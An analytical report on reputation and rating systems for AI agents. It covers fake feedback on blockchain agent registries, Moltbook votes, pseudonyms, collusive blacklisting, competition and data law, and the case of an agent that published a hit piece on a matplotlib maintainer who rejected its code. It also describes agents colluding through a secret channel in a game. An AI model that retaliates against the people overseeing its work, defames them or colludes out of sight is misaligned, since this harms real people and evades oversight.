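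The few records that included proof of payment suggest that mislabelling may be a real problem. On Base, 770 records had such proof, and the test flagged 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof means little, since the registry doesn't check it. However, 669 of the 770 gave a reference number that matched an actual payment, so at least 612 of the flagged records pointed to a real payment. The reviewers may have paid themselves or copied someone else's reference number, but some may have been real customers who got their first funds from the same place.

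*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for making agents' payments safer, repeats the figures but more cautiously describes the flagged reviewers as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns", which is fairer than calling them all fake.

Some groups of reviewers behaved in ways that are harder to explain as the innocent activity of separate customers. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers funded by one account wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, and these made up nearly three-quarters of all feedback on the chain. Almost three-quarters of these reviewers' scores were exactly 70, and they posted 6,295 records in a single day. On Base, 80 accounts funded through one smart contract each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts did nothing afterwards.

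Coordinated feedback isn't always self-promotion. For agents on BNB Smart Chain with both flagged and unflagged feedback, removing the flagged records raised scores by a median of 9 points. On Base, 98.5% of rated agents without even a link to a description had flagged feedback, and there is little point in promoting an agent that offers nothing. Some of the accounts leaving this feedback may belong to automated rating services, or to people hoping to be rewarded for activity.

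On Ethereum, the flagged feedback looks more like self-promotion. It appeared for 81% of rated agents with a valid file and a listed service, compared with 9% of those with no link to a file. For agents in the first group that also had other feedback, removing the flagged records lowered scores by a median of 16 points.

Whatever the motive, a client would be wrong to read these scores as the verdicts of many independent customers. A separate dataset shows this without any funding test. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) includes feedback on the first 10,000 agents registered there, and 645 of its 980 feedback records came from a single account.

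### How many ratings does it take?

A client lists the reviewers it wants to count, and the registry returns the plain average of the values they gave, so there is no official score. The standard warns against counting everyone. But a client that knows none of the reviewers has little basis for choosing among them, because the systems that were supposed to rate reviewers don't exist yet.

Suppose, then, that a client counts everyone. If an agent has n ratings that average m, a new rating x changes the average to (nm + x)/(n + 1). To move the average to a target t, an attacker needs

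x = (n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent in Xiong and colleagues' data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single new rating of about −155,000 (−1,552 × 99.9) would bring that average down to 0. The registry accepts any value from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, so one record could cancel all 1,552 ratings. A large positive value would raise a bad agent's average just as easily.

A client can prevent this by ignoring values outside the range from 0 to 100. An attacker who wants to raise an average then has to post several ratings of 100. The number needed is

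k = n(t − m)/(100 − t),

rounded up. Suppose clients hire only agents that average at least 90. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four fake ones to qualify, while an agent with 400 ratings at the same average needs 400.

A long record therefore offers some protection, but few agents have one. Rated agents averaged 2.0 records on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. For labels that seemed to use the 100-point scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

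Pushing an agent below such a threshold takes even fewer fake ratings. A rating of 0 is 90 points below a threshold of 90, while a rating of 100 is only 10 points above it, so one fake 0 offsets nine fake 100s. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 85 needs ten ratings of 100 to reach 90, but one with 20 ratings averaging 95 falls below 90 after two zeros. Even the agent with 1,552 ratings would fall below 90 after 171 zeros. Clients that insist on very high scores therefore make it easier for rivals to smear good agents.

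### What does a fake rating cost?

Posting a record costs only the transaction fee. The median fee was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. At the median Base fee, posting the 171 zeros would cost about 46 cents.

An agent that cheats a client can also buy back its good score. If the client posts a 0, nine top ratings from fake clients are enough to offset it when the threshold is an average of 90, and they cost about 2.4 cents on Base. A client that relies on the average therefore gives agents almost no reason to be honest.

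Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a fake rating with the payments that agents on Base received. Among agents whose payments they could identify, the mean total was $16.74 and the median was $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of a fake rating. These totals omit payments that they couldn't match to a single agent, so some agents earned more.

But the ratio of 259 exaggerates the attacker's profit, because a fake rating doesn't bring in an agent's entire income. On eBay, the established postcard dealer's reputation raised his prices by about 8%. If a faked reputation were worth the same share of $0.70, it would bring in 5.7 cents, still 21 times the cost of one rating. This estimate is rough because it assumes AI clients would pay the same premium for a good reputation as postcard collectors did.

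The sums are small so far, and Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone had lost money by trusting a faked score. Larger losses are possible if clients automate their decisions. *AgentValve* points out that an agent could put any amount at risk if it sets payments directly from a score, because the reputation registry doesn't limit them.

### Votes on Moltbook

Scores can also be uninformative even when nobody is faking them. Moltbook is a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026, with upvotes, downvotes and a reputation score called karma. Two studies disagree about whether its votes are informative.

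*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the 40 days ending on March 9, 2026. Of the posts, 53.9% had no upvotes and 99.1% had no downvotes. There was less than one downvote for every 100 upvotes, whereas downvotes typically make up 10–20% of votes on Reddit. Longer posts got hardly any more upvotes than shorter ones, and karma had almost no correlation with an agent's activity (r = 0.050) or number of followers (r = 0.001). The agent with the most karma, about 235,000, had written only four posts.

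Some of this comes from the agents' instructions. Agents typically fetch a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follow it step by step. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the checklist. A good post may therefore have no upvotes.

Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* and reached the opposite conclusion. They found a moderate correlation between karma and followers (r = 0.43), which they read as evidence that agents trust others with a proven record.

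The correlation doesn't support that reading. It leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in followers unexplained, and more visible agents may collect both more karma and more followers. Ting and colleagues also didn't check whether agents with high karma were more reliable, which is what a client would need to know. Their sample was also far smaller and covered only agents whose posts they had retrieved.

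Zerhoudi and colleagues' case also has gaps. The correlation of r = 0.001 doesn't rule out a relationship between karma and follower count among ordinary agents, because a few accounts with enormous karma and few followers can hide it. Length and links are also poor measures of a post's quality, so their weak correlation with upvotes doesn't prove that voters ignored quality. The near absence of downvotes is stronger evidence, because agents can't use votes to spot a bad agent if almost nobody downvotes.

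On Moltbook, posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma received a comment or an upvote 95.8% of the time, compared with 54% of posts overall. This gives operators a reason to fake votes, and even one fake upvote would put a post ahead of the 53.9% that have none. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on people by Muchnik and others (2013), in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Nobody has shown that Moltbook's agents respond to upvotes in this way.

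### Starting again under a new name

If an agent can return under a new name, it can escape a bad score without faking a better one. Friedman and Resnick (2001) model how this affects cooperation in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In each round of their model, players are randomly paired for a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can change their names for free.

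If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round. A defector gains 1 but loses 2 in the next round, because it gets −1 instead of 1 while it makes amends. Defecting therefore brings no net gain as long as players have at least an even chance of playing the next round.

Free name changes break this arrangement. A player can defect, take a new name and meet its next partner as a trusted newcomer. It gets 2 in every round instead of 1, and other players never punish it.

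Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept worse treatment at first. For example, established players might defect against a newcomer in its first round while the newcomer cooperates. The newcomer loses 1 instead of gaining 1, so an agent that takes a new name to avoid punishment loses as much as it would have from the punishment. But honest newcomers suffer the same loss. A newcomer and an established player together earn 1 in that round, half of the 2 they would have earned if both had cooperated.

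Friedman and Resnick looked for a less wasteful arrangement than distrusting every newcomer. For instance, players could distrust newcomers only in rounds that follow a defection by an established player. This works if nobody ever makes a mistake, but with even a few mistakes or malicious players, someone in a large population defects in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that under those conditions no equilibrium achieves much more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers does. Charging an entry fee for each name allows players to trust newcomers, but it shuts out those who expect to gain little from taking part.

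Kim and Murase's principle of helping agents of unknown reputation is risky where identities are easy to replace, as they are under ERC-8004. Operators registered up to 182 agents in a single transaction. By mid-May they had registered 173,473 agents on the three blockchains, and on each one at most 15% of agents had a valid file that listed a service. Each identity is also a token that its owner can sell. Because the registry files feedback under the agent's number, a buyer can acquire a good record that someone else earned.

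In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that chooses in each period between honest work and cheating. If it cheats, it starts again from a worse position. A good reputation gives the agent more future business to lose, but clients also entrust it with more money that it could steal. Even when a new identity is almost free, the main penalty for cheating may be the time it takes to win clients back.

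These effects can cancel out. Suppose a translator takes ten jobs a week at $20 each, paid in advance, and makes $1 of profit on each. If it keeps a week's payments and does no work, it gets $200 instead of $10, but then loses its $10 weekly profit until it has rebuilt its business under a new name. If it values later income as much as income now, cheating is more profitable when rebuilding takes less than 19 weeks. If a better reputation doubles the number of jobs, the gain from cheating and the weekly loss both double, so the limit stays at 19 weeks. A client that pays in advance is therefore no safer with the busier translator, unless a larger business takes longer to rebuild.

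Fake ratings shorten that time. Friedman and Resnick assume that the public history is true, so a new name always starts with an empty record and has to earn a good one. On Base, an operator could give a new agent 20 perfect ratings for about 5 cents. If clients believed them, the agent could cheat again almost immediately, without earning a good record first.

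## Can shared reputations be used to shut others out?

Fake ratings can drive an honest competitor out of business as well as protect a cheat. Clients who withhold work have seldom seen the reported behavior themselves, so a false report harms its target as much as a true one if they believe it.

### Why distant merchants shunned a cheat

The best-known historical case of deserved ostracism concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could cut his costs by having a colleague in Palermo sell his goods there. But the colleague could report a lower price than he received and keep the difference.

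Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argues that the Maghribi traders prevented their agents from cheating them through a "coalition". Members hired only other members as agents and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. An agent who cheated a known cheat kept his good name, as he would under simple standing.

In Greif's model, a merchant turns away a skilled agent who stole from somebody else because an honest agent is cheaper to employ. Suppose an agent could steal goods worth 40. If he has a clean record, he would also lose work worth 30 from other merchants by stealing, so the promise of future business worth a little over 10 keeps him honest. A known cheat has no other work to lose, so he would need a promise worth more than 40. Merchants therefore avoid cheats out of self-interest, which makes the threat of ostracism credible, unlike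 the one in Zhu and colleagues' proof.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reject this account. They point out that the traders could go to Jewish courts, Muslim judges and the sultan's officials, and that the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Traders who cooperated informally often also had legal partnerships, which set out each side's investment and share of the profits. The traders did business with outsiders too. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work. In the version later published under the same title, they accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements, but say it was neither exclusive nor clearly defined.

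Greif (2012) replies in *The Maghribi traders* that he never denied the traders used courts, and that the question is how far courts kept distant agents honest. He says the studies that Edwards and Ogilvie cite mention only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. That count may be too low, because the surviving documents come from a synagogue storeroom, which is unlikely to have held a Muslim court's records.

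Despite the tone of their dispute, both sides accept that reputation and courts worked side by side, so the traders are poor evidence that reputation works without courts. Greif himself says that courts made cheating public, helped to define it, and settled debt disputes that might otherwise have led to damaging ostracism.

### An accusation that outlived its rebuttal

One of the disputed cases may have been mistaken ostracism. Word spread that Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, had embezzled another Maghribi's money. According to Greif, merchants as far as Sicily then cancelled their dealings with him. Abūn complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody in the region would go into partnership with him.

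Edwards and Ogilvie think the law mattered more than reputation here, partly because a translation of one letter mentions a "court". Greif answers that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any hall where people gathered. He also quotes the historian Goldberg, who concluded that Abūn cleared his name but had little success keeping or extending his network.

In Greif's model, clearing one's name may not be enough. Suppose a merchant privately believes that Abūn is innocent but expects everyone else to keep shunning him. Abūn then has no other work to lose by cheating, so the merchant would have to pay him as much as he would pay a real thief to keep him honest. This gives the merchant a reason to avoid Abūn whether or not he did anything wrong. Ostracism can therefore outlast the belief that started it, unless enough merchants learn of the acquittal and expect one another to act on it.

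An AI agent that has been shut out gets no new reports because it has no work. Its last bad report remains the most recent one on its record, and clients never see the evidence that would change their minds. The assessment rule can make this worse. Under shunning, for example, anyone who deals with the agent also gets a bad reputation.

Clients may also exclude an agent because of the reputation of similar agents. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) models players who judge some people by their group's reputation instead of their individual reputations. Stereotyping can raise or lower cooperation, depending on how widely reputations are shared. But it can spread and become hard to displace even where it reduces cooperation and lets defectors in.

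In the running example, where reports are right nine times in ten, an agent gives up 1 by acting honestly and gets 3.6 in later help. If clients instead judge each of 20 agents by the group's average record, that 3.6 is split among all of them. The agent gets only 0.18, so it does better to cheat, as it would in any group of more than three. But if one operator owns all 20 agents, the operator collects the whole 3.6. Judging agents by their owner's record can therefore keep them honest, while judging unrelated agents by the model they run on removes their reason to behave well.

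Group reputations can also divide a market. Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, models players who know the members of their own group individually but give every member of another group the same reputation. Depending on the assessment rule, the stable outcome can be cooperation with everyone or cooperation only within the group. In the second case, outsiders can't gain the group's cooperation by behaving well.

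### A silent cheat and two liars

Zhu and colleagues ran two tests of whether ALIGN's agents can resist exploitation. In the first, they added a greedy agent that always defected and never posted a message. The other agents mostly posted negative messages about it, and those running on reasoning models criticised it in 92% of encounters. Agents on all eight models helped it less than half the time. They also helped it less often over 30 interactions than over 8, as bad reports accumulated.

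The ostracism here was deserved and worked as intended, but the test was easier because the greedy agent posted no reports. Only recipients post reports in this game, so donors could refuse the greedy agent without having to justify the refusal or having it appear on their records.

In the second, harder test, two colluding agents always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. Zhu and colleagues found that with most, but not all, of the eight models, the regular agents earned more on average than the colluders.

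Zhu and colleagues attribute this resistance to agents checking public reports against their own experience. Suppose colluder X takes an agent's help and later refuses to help others, while colluder Y keeps praising X. Any agent X refused knows that Y's praise is unreliable, and can discount Y's complaints about other agents too. Because the colluders defected constantly, the other agents had many chances to notice such contradictions.

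A difference in average earnings can't show whether the slander harmed any particular agent. In ALIGN's donation game, each agent earns about 15.4 under full cooperation. Suppose the slander shuts out one of seven regular agents completely, so that it earns nothing, while the other six still earn 15.4. The average is then 13.2, well above what two shunned colluders would earn, so the test would count this as a success.

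The colluders were also easier to catch than a competent coalition would be, because there were only two of them and they cheated everyone. Colluders who did good work for most clients and lied only about one competitor would earn good reputations, and few agents would have experience that contradicted them. The test also didn't cover a target whom nobody else had met. In that case, clients could check the reporter's record but would have no experience of their own to compare with the accusation.

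### How many liars does it take to block a newcomer?

A simple calculation shows how vulnerable such a target is. Suppose a newcomer always does good work, and each job comes from a random client who then posts one report. A share s of clients belong to a coalition and always post bad reports, while the rest always post good ones. Clients keep hiring the newcomer until its bad reports outnumber its good ones, then stop permanently.

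Let x be the chance that this eventually happens. The first report is bad with probability s, which ends the newcomer's career at once. If it is good, the newcomer is one report further from exclusion, so its balance has to fall by one twice, and each fall has probability x. This gives

x = s + (1 − s)x²,

and for s below one half the answer is x = s/(1 − s).

The table compares this rule with two others. The strictest rule excludes an agent forever after a single bad report, as in Zhu and colleagues' proof that gossip can sustain cooperation. The most lenient gives every newcomer five jobs before clients consult its record.

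| Share of clients in the coalition | Excluded within five jobs if one bad report is enough | Ever excluded if bad reports must outnumber good | Same rule after five guaranteed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 11% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 25% | 7% |
| 30% | 83% | 43% | 23% |
| 40% | 92% | 67% | 53% |

A coalition of a fifth of all clients can therefore exclude a quarter of perfect newcomers. Guaranteed early jobs help because honest reports can then arrive before anyone acts on the false ones. If the coalition includes at least half of all clients, it eventually excludes everyone under all three rules.

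The table also applies when clients are honest but make mistakes. If each client misjudges one good job in ten, the first row gives the share of newcomers that lose their careers as a result.

Established agents are much safer. With 30% of clients in the coalition, an agent with ten more good reports than bad ones has about a one in 11,000 chance of exclusion. A coalition of existing sellers could therefore keep rivals out with little risk of being excluded themselves if others copied their methods.

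All this assumes that colluders have to hire the newcomer before they can report on it. Registries that follow ERC-8004 let them report without hiring it. If clients require an average rating of at least 90 out of 100, one zero excludes any agent with fewer than nine other ratings, so for these agents the requirement has the same effect as the strictest rule in the table.

The colluders in ALIGN followed a script, so that test doesn't show whether agents would choose to form a coalition. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents chose to use a secret communication channel in the game Liar's Bar. Once they could talk in private, they readily divided the other players into allies and targets. Over 31 games, the two allies sent each other 1,869 messages, about 60 per game, in which they called their bond "unbreakable" and discussed how to target "non-alliance"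 players. However, Liar's Bar is a contest, not a marketplace, and the wording of the messages doesn't show how much harm the alliance did.

### When is a shared blacklist illegal?

A client can usually refuse to hire an agent for any reason. Competition law can apply when businesses refuse together, which lawyers call a group boycott. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Supreme Court has applied it to shared blacklists for more than a century.

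In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), associations of lumber retailers had circulated lists of wholesalers who sold directly to consumers. The retailers had not explicitly promised to stop buying from those wholesalers, but the Supreme Court inferred that the lists were meant to make them stop and ruled against the associations.

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement makers had exchanged information about customers who paid late, but hadn't agreed on how to treat them. Late payment matters to any seller deciding whether to give credit, whereas selling directly to consumers harmed only the retailers who had to compete with it.

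A group boycott isn't always illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't automatically unlawful unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something businesses needed to compete.

European law takes a similar approach to shared records. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice considered a register that lenders used to check whether borrowers had repaid earlier loans. It held that such a register doesn't in principle restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, the register doesn't reveal which lender supplied the information, and all lenders can use it on equal terms.

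These rulings concerned people and companies, so applying them to AI agents takes some guesswork. A registry of factual reports that each client weighs for itself resembles the cement makers' exchange. If established translation agents agreed to post bad reports about a cheaper rival, they would be closer to the lumber retailers, with the added problem that the reports would be false. A marketplace that removes every agent below a certain score makes the decision for all its clients. The 1985 ruling suggests that removal matters most when the agent cannot find work elsewhere.

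The hardest case is exclusion without any agreement. If thousands of clients run on the same model, read the same registry and apply the same threshold, they will all reject the same newcomer without communicating with each other. The newcomer could be shut out of the whole market even though nobody organised a boycott, and US courts don't treat parallel decisions alone as proof of an agreement.

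## What happens when AI agents spread judgements about people?

AI agents publish judgements about people as well as each other, and a person can't start again under a new name as easily as an agent can. The best-documented case began in February 2026 with a small change to some free software.

### A rejected contribution

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular code library for drawing graphs, and helps decide which proposed changes to accept. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed one on GitHub, where the volunteers keep and discuss the library's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work for days with little supervision. The proposed change replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three places, which cut the running time by 36% according to the agent's own measurement.

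Shambaugh closed the request. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution. The agent then searched through his past work and published an article about him on its blog. The article, dated February 11, accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". According to Willison (2026), the agent also commented "Judge the code, not the coder" under the closed request, with a link to the article.

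In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent argued that Shambaugh was hypocritical to reject a 36% speedup because of who wrote it when he had got a 25% speedup of his own accepted. The post also lists what the agent had learned, including "Research is weaponizable". Shambaugh had written up the task as an exercise for beginners, which took him longer than the fix itself would have, though many programmers would agree that code should be judged on its merits. The maintainers later decided that the speedup depended too much on the machine to be worth accepting from anyone.

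The agent later published an apology but left the article up. Shambaugh gave his account on February 12. A day later the technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute and attributed quotations to him that he had never written. The site admitted in an *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had made them up.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator mostly sent it messages of a few words, such as "respond how you want", and says they did not order the article or read it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator apologised to Shambaugh "if"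 the experiment had harmed him, but didn't explain why they had kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

### Did the agent act alone?

The posts and GitHub records show what happened and in what order, but not who decided to attack Shambaugh. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an AI did it.

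Shambaugh's main evidence is the agent's activity record. He found that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the article eight hours in. The research and the long posts also came too quickly for a person to have produced them. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it hardly helps to choose between the other two explanations, because an operator could have typed "write about this guy" in a few seconds and the rest of the record would look the same.

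The answer to that question depends largely on the operator's word, and the operator has a reason to play down their part. One line of their statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.

The operator also published the file of instructions that gave the agent its personality. It included the phrase "scientific programming God" as a description of the agent and the instruction "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh points out that the file contains none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The agent could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the combative lines appeared. So even if nobody ordered the article, it's unclear whether a person wrote the instructions that made it likely.

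Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026), written before the operator came forward, argued that evidence of AI autonomy tends to disappear once the instructions are public. The operator's account contradicts the article's suspicion that the incident was a laboratory experiment, but gives more support to its point about instructions. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* had noted a fill-in-the-blanks template for the agent's blog posts, and the operator later confirmed telling the agent to blog often. Writing an article was therefore routine for this agent, regardless of who chose the target.

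Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters little, because attacks that are easy to launch and untraceable are dangerous either way. That is true of the damage, but autonomy matters for prevention. The threat of punishment might deter an operator who orders an attack, whereas an operator who never reads the agent's posts needs a reason to start reading them.

### Can a machine gossip?

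The philosophers Krueger and Osler (2025) had already discussed a milder version of this behaviour in *AI gossip*, which argues that chatbots such as ChatGPT can gossip as well as make things up. In their view, as VICE's *AI Chatbots Are Sharing Rumors About Real People, and There's No Oversight* explains, gossip needs a speaker, a listener and an absent third party, and often conveys a negative judgement instead of a neutral fact. A chatbot that tells a user a journalist is unscrupulous meets that description.

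One can object that chatbots don't gossip, because gossip is a social act. People gossip to warn a friend or hurt a rival, and they risk their own reputation if they are caught lying. A chatbot has no friends or rivals, so on this view it only produces false text that mentions a person, much as it might invent a book. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) offers some support for this view, arguing that language models are indifferent to whether their output is true, which makes their errors "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense.

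A chatbot's lack of a stake in the people involved matters more than its indifference to the truth, which many human gossips share. In the model by Wu, Számadó and colleagues, a gossiper's only reason to be honest is its stake in the other parties. If chatbots have no such stake, the threat of a bad reputation won't discipline them, though it may discipline the companies that run them.

The objection is weaker against an agent with a task. Rathbun's article served the goal of getting its code accepted, and the agent posted the link where Shambaugh would see it. That is more than stray false text, whether or not the agent acted with malice. The person being written about may not care about the distinction. The University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame* lists humiliation, anxiety and distress among the harms, and mentions chatbots that falsely linked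 people to bribery and sexual harassment.

### How a judgement travels

A published judgement can reach other AI systems in two ways. The faster one is retrieval, when somebody asks a chatbot about a person and it searches the web and summarises what it finds. Shambaugh said in WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* that the agent's article was on the first page of Google results for his name within a day. He imagined a future employer asking ChatGPT to check his application and being told that he was "a controversial guy".

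The judgement can also spread more slowly, through training. If a developer includes the article in a new model's training data, the model may repeat the judgement months later without a source page to cite.

When AI agents repeat a judgement about a person, its source can get lost. "An agent whose code he rejected calls him prejudiced" becomes "critics call him prejudiced", and then "he is controversial". By the third version, the reader can't tell that there was only one critic, or that it was an AI agent whose code he had rejected. A model's biases about names and prestigious sources may also affect each retelling.

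Losing the source also makes one accusation look like several. Suppose an employer thinks 5% of applicants are seriously difficult to work with, and a hostile article is four times as likely to appear about a difficult person as about anyone else. One article about an applicant should raise the employer's estimate that they are difficult to about 17%. Three independent articles should raise it to about 77%. If the second and third articles merely rewrite the first, the estimate should still be 17%, but an employer who can't see that will arrive at 77%.

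The usual example of AI agents spreading judgements about a person is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who had written about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Sydney chatbot. RTTNews' *Do AI Chatbots Gossip About Users* reports that friends later sent him screenshots of other companies' chatbots criticising him. Google's Gemini called his journalism sensationalist, and Meta's Llama 3 ended a long rant with "I hate Kevin Roose."

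Researchers suspect that these models had absorbed online discussion of the Sydney episode. This is plausible but unconfirmed, and people wrote much of that discussion. The case is therefore weak evidence for what Krueger and Osler call "feral" gossip, which passes from machine to machine and can become harsher as it spreads because nobody checks whether it is plausible.

The Ars Technica mistake is better documented, since the site admitted that an AI tool had produced the quotations. But the tool invented quotations from Shambaugh rather than repeating the agent's judgement of him. Shambaugh guesses that it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI systems, and made up the quotations instead. He also asked several chatbots to research his case, and their safety filters often ended the conversation. Commenters on his blog offered another explanation, which was that people had filled the agent's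 pages with a phrase that makes Claude refuse to answer. Under either explanation, his trials don't show what an employer's chatbot would conclude.

These anecdotes don't show how often this happens. To measure the spread, a researcher could publish a distinctive false claim about an invented person, then record which systems repeat it, how soon, and whether they name the source. Even a basic count of incidents would help. In November, Matias (2026) asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment.

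The effect on human readers is a little clearer. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account of the dispute. This figure is only his impression, but it suggests many people judged the dispute by whichever version they read first.

### Who is there to complain about?

A person who wants redress must first find someone responsible. Rathbun's operator was anonymous and switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. *How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the more basic problem that, when several models and copies work together, it may be unclear where one agent ends and the next begins.

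People harmed by what an untraceable agent publishes can ask the website to remove the text, ask a court to make the website reveal who owns the account, or publish a reply. AI Frontiers' *We Need Better Infrastructure* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that they have no recourse.

Shambaugh replied, and he believes it worked, at least for now. But he already understood how such agents operate and had hours to write on the day of the attack. Replying also put him in the news around the world, which the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes as a tremendous loss of privacy.

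### Suing over a false statement

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States, the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to a third party and was at least negligent in doing so.

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first major American ruling on a chatbot's output. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrote that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The journalist soon realised the claim was false and never published it.

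In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, wouldn't have taken the text as fact. It also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault and hadn't suffered any loss.

Two other American cases ended without a ruling on whether the company was liable. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, Bing had confused a businessman with a convicted criminal of almost the same name. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in 2025, after its chatbot had wrongly said he was at the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

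A German court has since been tougher. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims In Its AI Overviews* (Moody, 2026) reports that Google's AI summaries linked two Munich publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. None of the pages the summaries cited made that link. The publishers complained to Google but didn't get an adequate response. The Regional Court of Munich treated the summaries as Google's own statements, unlike a list of search results, and issued a temporary injunction against repeating the claims.

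Unlike the text in *Walters*, Rathbun's article was public, and at least some readers believed it. A lawsuit would still be difficult. American courts generally protect opinions, and "insecure" or "prejudiced" would probably count as opinions unless they implied false facts. Shambaugh says the article also presented invented details as true, and those would be easier to sue over if they damaged his reputation. He would then have to identify the operator and persuade a court that the operator was negligent to let an agent publish articles about people that the operator hadn't read.

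### Correcting the data

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand that an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them, and in some cases delete it, without proving damage to their reputation. The organisation must also pass the correction on to everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This rule directly addresses the problem of inaccurate copies, but an agent that posts on the open web has no list of who read the post.

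Correcting a trained model is harder than correcting a file. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authorities that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but couldn't correct the date. In 2025 noyb filed another complaint, for a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The same answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

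The GDPR has other limits. Opinions are hard to prove inaccurate, and the law makes exceptions for journalism and free expression. It protects people, not AI agents, although a rating of an agent may count as personal data if it can be used to identify the person who runs the agent. Whether the law applied to Rathbun's operator depends partly on where they live. Shambaugh found some clues about their location but chose not to publish them.

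The GDPR also protects people against automated scores by restricting decisions with serious consequences that a machine makes alone. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A service that scored people for other companies' agents might therefore be responsible when those agents refuse someone because of its score.

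### When is it illegal to score people?

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers private companies as well as governments, and applies when all of these conditions hold:

- An AI system evaluates or classifies people or groups of people over a period of time.
- It does so on the basis of their social behaviour, or of personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
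- The resulting score leads to worse treatment.
- That treatment either takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

Rathbun's article doesn't meet these conditions, because it was a single attack and produced no score. A marketplace that stops offering credit to clients who repeatedly fail to pay is probably also allowed, since the penalty is proportionate to the behaviour and applies in the same context. Ratings of AI agents fall outside the ban unless they work as scores of the people behind them.

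Suppose customer-service AI agents record how politely people treat them, a company turns the records into a score, and landlords' AI agents use the score to reject tenants. This would very likely break the EU's ban on social scoring. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban can apply even when one organisation produces the score and another uses it.

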